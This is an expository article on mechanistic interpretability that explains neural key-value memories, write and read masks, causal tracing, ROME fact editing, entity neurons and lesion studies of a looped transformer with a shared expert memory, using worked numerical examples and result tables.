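# Blocking what a neural memory stores and what it retrieves: write and read interventions as evidence of where knowledge sits

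## How a network writes to a memory and reads from it

A memory component is a part of a neural network that stores information for later use, either while the network processes one text or permanently, in the weights set by training. Information enters it along a write path and leaves it along a read path. In some designs, a researcher can block either path separately and measure how the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use such experiments to find which part of a network holds a given concept or fact. What they can learn from these experiments depends on how the memory works.

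### The network around the memory

Most of the networks discussed here are language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, in many small steps, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

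The usual design is the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a stack of layers around a residual stream. The stream holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers, and the last vector determines the next-token probabilities.

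Attention moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and a token whose query closely matches an earlier token's key receives a large share of that token's value. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately. They multiply its vector by one matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function and multiply the result by another matrix. Some large models replace a single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

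Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Networks use softmax to weigh keys, choose experts and produce the final probabilities. Because the sum is fixed, no share can fall without another rising, which matters later for masks.

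### Writing during a text, writing during training

A network can write to memory while it processes a text or while it is trained. As it processes a text, a recurrent network carries a fixed-size state from token to token and updates it at each one. Attention keeps the key and value of every token so far, so its memory grows with the text. Both kinds of memory are lost when the text ends. Training writes to the weights, which persist. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) call a matrix that changes within a text "fast weights" and parameters that training sets and then usually freezes "slow weights".

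A linear layer trained by plain gradient descent is exactly equivalent to a key-value memory of its own training, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) describes. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, start from a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. One training step adds v·xᵀ to W, where v is the error signal at the layer's output times the negative step size. After many steps, the layer's response to a new input q is the untrained matrix's response plus the sum of every past v, each weighted by how well its x matches q. Individual facts are still not easy to find, because all the training examples share one matrix.

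For an experimenter, the two kinds of memory differ mostly in when they are written. A memory that fills up during a text is written and read every time the model runs, so the experimenter can block either step. A memory in the weights is written during training, so blocking the write means interfering with training. After training, the experimenter can still use suppression, which sets the component's whole output to zero; a lesion, which sets a chosen group of its parameters to zero; or an edit, which changes parameters so that the model gives a new answer for one fact. The backbone is the part of the network outside the memory component.

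### The simplest memory

Take a matrix M that starts at zero. To store something, the network produces a key k, which is the address, and a value v, which is the content, and updates the matrix:

M ← M + g_w · v kᵀ

The product v kᵀ is a grid in which row i, column j holds the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. The write gate g_w is a number, computed by learned rules and usually between 0 and 1, that scales how much goes in. To retrieve something, the network produces a query q and computes

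r = g_r · M q

where g_r is the read gate. Nam and Seo (2023), in *Neural Attention Memory*, define a memory in this form, with an optional extra term for erasing. The idea itself is older. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a simplified, linear form of attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s that writes such products into a finite memory.

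Suppose a text says that Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lima. Let Anna's key be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), let Oslo's value be (2, 1) and Lima's (0, 3), and keep both gates at 1. The first write gives M the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The second write changes the rows to (2, 0) and (1, 3). The query (1, 0) then returns (2, 1), which is Oslo, and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 3), which is Lima. Recall is exact because the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular. Nam and Seo give a general proof for such keys.

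A matrix with two columns has room for only two such keys. With more pairs, keys overlap and their values mix. If Ben's key had been (0.6, 0.8), a query for Anna would return (2, 2.8), which is Oslo plus 0.6 of Lima. *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on recurrent memories, describes the result as a superposition of the stored values, each weighted by the similarity of its key to the query.

Erasing helps only in part, because it restores the newest pair but not the older one. With Nam and Seo's extra term fully on, the network first looks up what M already returns for the new key and subtracts it. Ben's query then gives exactly (0, 3) again, but Anna's gives (1.28, 2.44) instead of (2, 1). So a researcher who blocks the writing of Ben's pair in such a matrix also changes the answer about Anna. Many recurrent models also have a forget gate, which shrinks the old contents before each write.

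### Why both blocks should have the same effect

A network can also have several slots, each with its own contents, write gate and read gate. A write mask sets one slot's write gate to zero, and a read mask sets its read gate to zero. Under the write mask the slot stays empty, so reading it gives g_r · 0 = 0. Under the read mask the slot fills as usual, but its contribution is 0 · M q, which is also 0. The backbone receives the same vector in both cases, so everything it computes afterwards is the same, including the probability of the next token. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prototype Transformer* that zeroing either gate in their language model, which is built from such slots, is equivalent to removing the slot's whole channel.

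The argument assumes the mask is on from the first token. A write mask that starts halfway through a text leaves the earlier contents in place, whereas a read mask immediately blocks access to them. Both masks must also cover the same material. In the example with Anna and Ben, closing the only read gate makes both cities unavailable, whereas skipping the second write makes only one unavailable.

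If an experiment meets these conditions and the two masks still give different results, something in the network or the method has to account for it. One possibility is a second reader. Suppose another layer also takes input from the slot. The write mask starves both readers, while the read mask closes one and leaves the other supplied. (The lookup that goes with erasing does not count, since its result goes back into the same slot and never reaches the backbone.)

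A second copy can have a similar effect, but only if the write and read masks affect it unequally. When one write operation fills two slots, blocking the write removes both copies, while blocking one slot's read gate prevents retrieval of only one. If the second copy has its own write and read paths, it reduces the effect of both masks equally, so no gap appears between them.

A subtler cause is that some gates rescale when one of them is masked. Suppose softmax sets the read gates of three slots to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a researcher masks the first slot by removing its score before the softmax, the mask also amplifies the other two slots, whose gates rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A write mask on the first slot would leave those two read gates unchanged, at least at that step. The linear attention in *SWGDN* raises a related problem, because it divides what it retrieves by a total that depends on the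 stored keys. If a write gate scales both the stored pairs and that total, halving every write does not change the output. Closing the gate for every write gives zero divided by zero, so the programmer has to define the result.

The last cause is adaptation. A network trained without a write gate, or without a read gate, can learn to do the missing gate's work by other means. Comparing two such networks therefore measures how well training can make up for each missing gate, rather than what the gate does in a finished model.

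Trained models also partly compensate for removed components without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from language models and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might have prepared a network for such losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect across many later layers in several models and called it imperfect and noisy. Self-repair cannot explain a difference in results between two masks that deliver the same vector to the backbone, because the later layers receive the same input in both cases. But with either mask, the measured effect may be smaller than the slot's normal contribution.

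### Three meanings of "stored here"

When a paper says that a concept is stored in part of a network, it may mean that the concept can be decoded there. To test this, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the concept from that part's recorded activity. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence about what information is present, but they ask for interventions before concluding that the network uses it. In the toy memory, a probe could find Lima in M even if the read gate were always at zero and the city never affected a prediction.

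Saying that a concept sits in one part of a network may also mean that removing the part damages the concept. Masks, suppression and lesions test this. Damage shows that the answer depends on the part, but removing a part that only carries information from elsewhere would also cause damage. For example, closing the read gate g_r stops the model from answering about Ben, even though (0, 3) remains unchanged in the matrix. Lesioning the address also leaves the content intact, but queries can no longer retrieve it.

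Saying that a fact sits in one part of a network may instead mean that changing that part changes the answer. Adding (2, –2) times Ben's original key (0, 1) to M moves him to Oslo. The rows become (2, 2) and (1, 1), the query for Ben returns (2, 1), and Anna's answer stays the same. This edit changes the matrix that stores the fact. But a later layer that added (2, –2) to the residual stream whenever Ben came up would produce the same answer, with Lima still in the matrix. A successful edit therefore shows that a part can control the answer, but not whether the old fact was ever stored there. This limit matters for work on fact editing in ordinary transformers.

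A site is the smallest part of a network that can be altered to change one stored fact. Edit propagation refers to whether answers that depend on that fact also change. For example, if an edit changes Ben's location to Oslo, the model should also answer that he is in Norway.

### Controls and measures

Almost any damage to a network lowers the probability of something, so a drop after masking a slot is weak evidence that the slot stores a particular concept. A random control applies the same intervention to a slot picked by chance. A matched control uses a slot from the same layer with similar activity but no known link to the concept. The matched control is stricter because researchers tend to pick highly active slots as targets. If masking the target lowers a word's probability by 12% and masking matched slots lowers it by 10% on average, there is little evidence that the target is specifically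 linked to the concept. If the average for matched slots is only 0.5%, the evidence is strong. Unrelated words need checking too, in case the mask makes the model worse at everything.

Zero is one choice of replacement value, and it may rarely occur in a network's normal operation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing a value with zero and replacing it with its average as different doses of the same intervention. Two experiments described as "removing" a component may therefore have changed its value by different amounts.

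Studies usually report results as a relative probability change, the change in a word's probability as a percentage of its starting value. A fall from 4% to 3% is a relative change of –25%, while a fall from 80% to 79% is a relative change of –1.25%, although both are falls of one percentage point. Large relative changes are therefore easiest to obtain for words that started with a low probability, so a table of relative changes should also include the starting probabilities.

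Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a whole text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the text. For three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a mask halves the last probability, perplexity rises to about 5. In a text of a thousand tokens, halving one probability raises perplexity by only 0.07%, so a mask can make the model much worse at predicting a single word while leaving perplexity almost unchanged.

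## Ordinary transformers: tracing a fact and rewriting it

Most language models have no memory slots with labelled write and read gates. Training changes all of a model's weights, and the model retrieves a fact only through the same computation that produces every next word. To block writing or reading, a researcher first has to decide which part to treat as the memory, usually the feed-forward layers.

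### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this choice its basis. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are the layer's two weight matrices, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K acts as a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. Each key's match with x gives a coefficient, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. Later work usually calls a key and its value together a neuron. The layer uses no softmax, so silencing one neuron does not change the coefficients of the others in that layer.

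The key is the neuron's address, the value is its content, and the coefficient works like a read gate. Setting the value or the coefficient to zero removes the neuron's term from the sum. Setting the key to zero does the same, because ReLU of zero is zero, so lesioning a neuron's address has the same effect on the output as lesioning its content.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that matched it best. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these and found at least one for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often a topic, such as television shows.

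The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed the key's best-matching example. The two words almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement reached only about 3.5%, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Each layer's output also combined many values. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron.

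This description is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula, then compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a layer's activity into more readable parts.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied individual facts rather than general patterns, mainly in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle.

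1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the name again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

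The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of Seattle in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If Seattle has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 1% in the corrupted run and 31% in the restored run, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts, corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for an attention contribution. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers was also effective, but the model is about to produce its answer there anyway.

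Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations while keeping the restored token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now did almost nothing, while restoring one in the higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The early vectors therefore help mainly because the middle feed-forward layers process them. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change.

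They therefore proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Tracing alone cannot confirm that these layers look up the properties. It changes the model's activations on one text but not its weights, so a vector can restore the answer because it carries something an earlier layer looked up.

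### Rewriting one fact with ROME

To test the weights, Meng and colleagues changed them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, as a key-value matrix of the kind used for Anna and Ben. It replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The key k\* represents the subject, v\* is the new value, and C is the sum of k kᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all matrices that do this, Ŵ changes the outputs for the collected keys least, measured by squared error.

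In the earlier example, W had the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Anna's key (1, 0) returned Oslo, (2, 1), and Ben's key (0, 1) returned Lima, (0, 3). Suppose Carla has the key (0.6, 0.8), for which W returns (1.2, 3), and a researcher wants W to return Oslo instead. The edit must change that output by (0.8, –2). If the collected text contains six keys like Anna's and one like Ben's, C has 6 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.1, 0.8), the denominator is 0.7, and Λ is about (1.14, –2.86).

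After the edit, Carla's query returns (2, 1). Anna's answer shifts a little, to (2.11, 0.71), but Ben's shifts a lot, to (0.91, 0.71). Without C, Anna's would have moved to (2.48, –0.2) and Ben's to (0.64, 1.4). So including C makes the edit change the answers for common keys less and those for rare keys more.

In a real model, k\* is the activity at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over a set of short random texts placed before the name. An optimizer finds v\* by searching for a vector that makes the whole model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's other predictions about the subject close to what they were. The optimizer selects v\* for its effect on the answer, and nothing requires v\* to resemble what training had put there.

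Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. The table below shows results, in percent, for 7,500 of these statements on GPT-2 XL. The second and third columns give the share of cases in which the new answer became more likely than the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer stayed more likely than the new one.

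| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, also changed many answers about similar subjects. The limited version of fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems. When Meng and colleagues edited the model to put Pierre Curie's work in medicine, it credited him with the first vaccine but did not change the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan.

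However, each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, close to the location identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one layer is poor evidence that training put the original fact in that layer.

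### Blocking the path from the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models retrieve facts. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model must carry information from the tokens of "Beats Music" to the last token, where it predicts "Apple". Only attention moves information between tokens, so they blocked the last token from attending to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

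The experiment used about 1,200 correctly answered prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking its attention to the other words, which state the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject's properties afterwards.

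The block removes attention scores before the softmax, which has the side effect of raising the last token's attention to everything else. Information can also leave the subject's tokens in layers below the blocked window, which is why the block covers several layers at once.

They also tested which updates supply information about the subject. At the subject's last token, they took the 50 most likely words in the vector at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward updates at that token cut the count by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

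These two experiments come close to a write block and a read block on the same temporary memory, the vector at the subject's last token. But their results cannot show an asymmetry between storing and retrieving, because the 88% concerns how many related words the vector contains, while the 60% concerns the probability of one answer at the end of the prompt.

The same paper also weakens the case that feed-forward layers store facts and attention layers only retrieve them. An attention layer consists of parallel heads, each with its own weights. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output to the last token had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. In 30.2% of the cases where an attention layer did this (39.3% in GPT-J), the weights of at least one head themselves linked the subject to the answer. Blocking attention can therefore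 remove stored content as well as access to it.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. If tracing locates a fact at layer 17, editing it should work better at layer 17 than at a layer where the tracing effect is small.

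They tested GPT-J on 652 CounterFact facts that it answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and computed a rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. They edited at nine layers from the first to the last, including layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model.

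The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was –0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success across all facts and layers. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 easily changed many facts that had traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

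One weakness of the headline result is that ROME almost always works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within a layer. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at layer 28. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting representations to zero instead.

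They also changed the task, in case inserting a false fact was the wrong thing to compare with tracing. They tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and restoring the answer a model gives when noise obscures the subject. They also trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise, which closely mirrors causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. Their clearest contribution, about 3 points, was in the task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

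Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They did not test this explanation, which they sum up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". It resembles an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues, but the two papers disagree about whether a transformer's layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that rearranging them badly damages a model, which makes it puzzling that so many layers could hold the same fact.

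Their results undermine the practice of using a successful edit to confirm a localization. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing estimates where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights can control the answer.

### Replies and later tests

Geva and colleagues gave this discrepancy as the reason for their 2023 study of recall, and their account helps explain it. If early feed-forward layers add many properties of a subject to one vector, and attention later extracts one, an edit at any of several points can supply a different property for attention to extract.

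In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models and found that where the method locates a fact also depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, restoring early feed-forward layers had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

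The results changed when they held the most influential layers at their corrupted values instead. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut the recovery by 83.6% for feed-forward layers but only 8.3% for attention layers. In the DeepSeek model, doing the same to attention layers made no difference. When they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, early attention again looked important in both models.

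Choe and colleagues trust the last method most, because information can bypass an attention layer that is held at its corrupted value. They may be right, but they changed the measure along with the intervention, so either change could explain the conflict. The first two experiments tracked the probability of the correct answer, while the third counted how many of the 50 most likely words were related to the subject.

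Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, asked whether a researcher can predict if an intervention will change its target without damaging anything else. They built 3,000 test cases from nine question sets. For each case, they derived directions that separated a right answer from a wrong one inside Qwen3-1.7B and added them to the residual stream at various strengths. They counted an intervention as clean if it moved the target answer without harming answers to related or general questions, using random directions to set the thresholds.

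Clean interventions were uncommon. At layer 7, the best method produced at least one in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. Jing and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the outcome of interventions at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. One used static measurements, such as how well a layer separated right from wrong answers, and the other used the effect of a weak trial intervention at a strength of 0.1.

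They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a case where the event happens above one where it does not, so guessing scores 0.5. On a subset of 500 cases, a predictor of damage to related answers scored 0.58 using the model's initial confidence and basic details of the case and method. Adding the static measurements did not improve the score (0.57), but adding the weak trial raised it to 0.84. Two other models showed the same pattern.

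This supports Hase and colleagues' conclusion but does not repeat their test, because Jing and colleagues used neither causal tracing nor weight edits in the main experiment. They measured changes in the relative probability of two given answers, and free text did not improve reliably. The trial also does not replace a test of the edit itself, since its results were only weakly informative about ROME edits in a small follow-up.

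The layer chosen for reading a concept may not be the best one for intervening on it, which is a further reason to separate reading from control. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, measured how strongly first names bring up concepts such as competence at one middle layer chosen for each model. They then pushed the names' vectors along the concept's direction and measured the effect on a later two-way choice. In Ministral-3-3B, the push shifted the choice by 0.094 at the chosen layer and by 0.142 at layer 8, slightly earlier. The study concerns social judgements rather than facts, and only Ministral-3-3B, of the three main models, showed this mismatch in the reported comparison.

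### Entity cells

All these studies work with whole layers, attention heads or directions. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked instead for a single feed-forward neuron for each person, place or thing. They call such neurons entity cells, after neuroscience's "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

They took 200 well-known entities and wrote prompts about various attributes of each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activity of every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name and compared it with the neuron's normal level on 399 general prompts. Each neuron's score was the square of its average activity, divided by its standard deviation across prompts. Neurons that respond strongly and consistently therefore score highest. With an average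 of 6, a neuron scores 72 if its deviation is 0.5 but only 12 if its deviation is 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected recall by multiplying their activity by values from 1 down to –3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activity by –3 lowered a normalized score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test of selective damage.

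Multiplying the neuron's output by –3 is a stronger intervention than suppressing it, because the output is reversed and tripled, so later layers receive a signal pointing away from Obama. The test shows that the neuron can disrupt recall selectively, but a large drop in recall at –3 does not establish that recall depends on the neuron to the same extent.

Activating neurons gave more direct evidence. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average internal vector of an entity, and activated one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked the start of a correct answer among its five likeliest next tokens when it saw the real name. Activating the right neuron put the start of a correct answer back in the top five for 63.3% of the questions. Activating another entity's neuron did so for 1.8%, the same as using the average vector alone. The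 researchers chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the success rate.

The neurons also responded to different forms of a name. Most variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. After further training turned the model into an assistant, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

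Some of these neurons seem less specific than their name implies. In the published list, Madrid shares its top neuron with Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method records activity at the end of the name. These neurons may therefore respond to a word or a group of related ideas rather than one entity.

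The results were also much weaker in other model families. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each had 40 neurons that passed the damage test, but only 5 of those 40 passed the activation test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 passed, although reversing a neuron also harmed recall about the control entity.

### One site or many

On the localist reading, a fact or an entity has a small, identifiable site in the network. The best evidence for this reading is the activation test in Qwen2.5-7B. Activating a single early neuron was often enough for the model to recall facts about a particular entity when its name was missing, while activating a wrong neuron almost never worked. The weights were the same in every condition, so the new information came from the choice of neuron.

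A neuron's single fixed value can hardly encode Obama's wife, birthplace and party on its own, without the rest of the network. Yona and colleagues describe these entity cells as access points to facts that other circuits hold.

On the distributed reading, many parts of the network contribute to a fact and few would be enough alone. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives detailed evidence for this reading. It examines how the parts of another language model, Pythia-2.8b, contribute to the final word scores on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

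Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and boost the names of many countries, whatever the subject. A third group does both, and feed-forward layers also boost words that fit the relation. Italy gets the highest score because all four sources boost it. Some heads that attend to the subject even boost "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country.

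Both readings can be right, each about a different stage. One early neuron may help to identify the Colosseum, and dozens of later parts then produce "Italy" together. But the evidence for each stage comes from a different model, and the failures in Llama and Mistral suggest that the first stage may not always depend on one neuron. Models with an explicit memory avoid part of this difficulty, because a researcher can edit an entry whose location is already known.

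Setting a single neuron to zero should remove all of an entity's facts if the neuron is the only way to reach them, but much of the recall should survive if other parts of the model support the same answers. Reversing the neuron at three times its strength cannot distinguish between these readings, because a strong opposing signal could override an answer that many parts support, just as a ROME edit can override a fact from a different layer.

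## A shared memory: removing contents, removing addresses and changing a fact

In an ordinary transformer, a researcher has to guess which weights hold a fact before altering them. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, reduced this guesswork by training small transformers on invented facts and giving some of them an explicit memory. The memory is a single store of 128 experts that the network reads several times while answering one question. Niu removed the store's output, contents or addressing, and then rewrote single facts in it.

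### One-step and two-step questions

The facts form a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, for about 40,000 in all. A one-step question gives an entity and a relation, and the model must name the entity at the other end. A two-step question gives an entity and two relations.

If names replaced the meaningless tokens, "Dana, employer" might lead to a company called Norco, and "Norco, head office" to Turin. The answer to "Dana, employer, head office" would then be Turin. The two-step question does not mention Norco, the bridge entity, so the model has to work it out as an intermediate step.

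The task comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). They included every fact in training as a one-step question but used only 95% of the facts to build two-step training questions. Two-step questions built from the other 5% test whether a model can combine facts that appeared in training only as one-step questions.

Their eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates. It needed roughly 50 times as many updates to answer unseen two-step questions built from the 95%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions built from the 5%, it still scored zero after 2 million updates.

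Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the model stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the bridge entity, and the upper layers look up the second fact. The upper layers cannot use the lower layers' weights, so any fact used as a second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Training provides no incentive to store a fact there if it appears only in one-step questions. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would need either memory shared between layers or repeated use of the same layers.

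*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the prediction for loops. A block of four layers failed on the new combinations when applied once but succeeded when applied twice. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation as two passes, found the bridge entity but failed at the second step. However, the plain looped transformer described in *DiscoLoop* (2026) combined facts imperfectly, especially outside its training distribution.

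### Four models with and without a loop and a memory

Niu compared four models, each with 12 layers of computation, and trained each five times. The last column of the table shows when accuracy on the new combinations first passed 10%. Guessing would give about 0.4%.

| Model | Layers | Shared memory | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Plain | 12 different layers | none | never passed |
| Loop only | 3 layers, applied 4 times | none | 230,000–245,000 |
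| Memory only | 12 different layers | read after layers 3, 6 and 9 | 60,000–85,000 |
| Loop and memory | 3 layers, applied 4 times | read after passes 1, 2 and 3 | 45,000–65,000 |

Niu calls the combined design loop-memory coupling. If h is the vector that the three layers produce on one pass, the input to the next pass is

x = h + Mem(h)

leaving out a normalization step. The fourth pass has no memory read after it, so the backbone always processes the last thing the memory returned.

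Inside the memory, a router multiplies h by a 768-by-128 matrix to give each expert a score. The two experts with the highest scores run, and the memory returns a weighted mix of their outputs. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes each expert of this general kind as a key-value memory, much as Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers. Niu's store therefore has two levels of address. The router's scores determine which experts run, and the activity inside each expert sets how much each of its 320 value rows, which hold the content, contributes.

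Most of the memory models' head start came from their size. When Niu gave the models similar numbers of parameters, about 87 million, the loop-only model passed 10% after an average of 146,000 updates and the memory-only model after 449,000. In a looped model of that size, one memory read per question was not enough, but two worked about as well as three. The model still succeeded when one shared feed-forward network replaced the 128 experts. Learning to combine facts therefore required repeated access to the same weights, but not a store divided into experts. The division matters for the experiments that follow because it gives the experimenter separate places to damage or edit.

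### Removing the output, the contents or the addresses

The lesion results below are all from the combined model, averaged over five runs. Recall is the percentage of one-step questions the model answered correctly, which Niu measured on 4,000 of the trained facts. Two-step accuracy is for the new combinations.

| Intervention | Recall | Two-step accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.8 | 80.7 |
| Suppress the memory's output | 33 | – |
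| Zero the experts | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Zero the router | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero the backbone's feed-forward layers | 20.6 | 0.1 |

When its memory is suppressed, the combined model recalls only 33% of the facts, so most of its recall depends on the memory. But the loop-only model, whose backbone has the same shape, recalls 99.8% with no memory. A backbone of this size can therefore hold nearly all the facts when it is trained without a memory. The gap between 33% and 99.8% reflects how training divided the facts between the combined model's backbone and its memory, and does not show that recall requires a memory. The combined model's backbone may also hold more than 33% of the facts, because suppression removes an input that it received throughout training.

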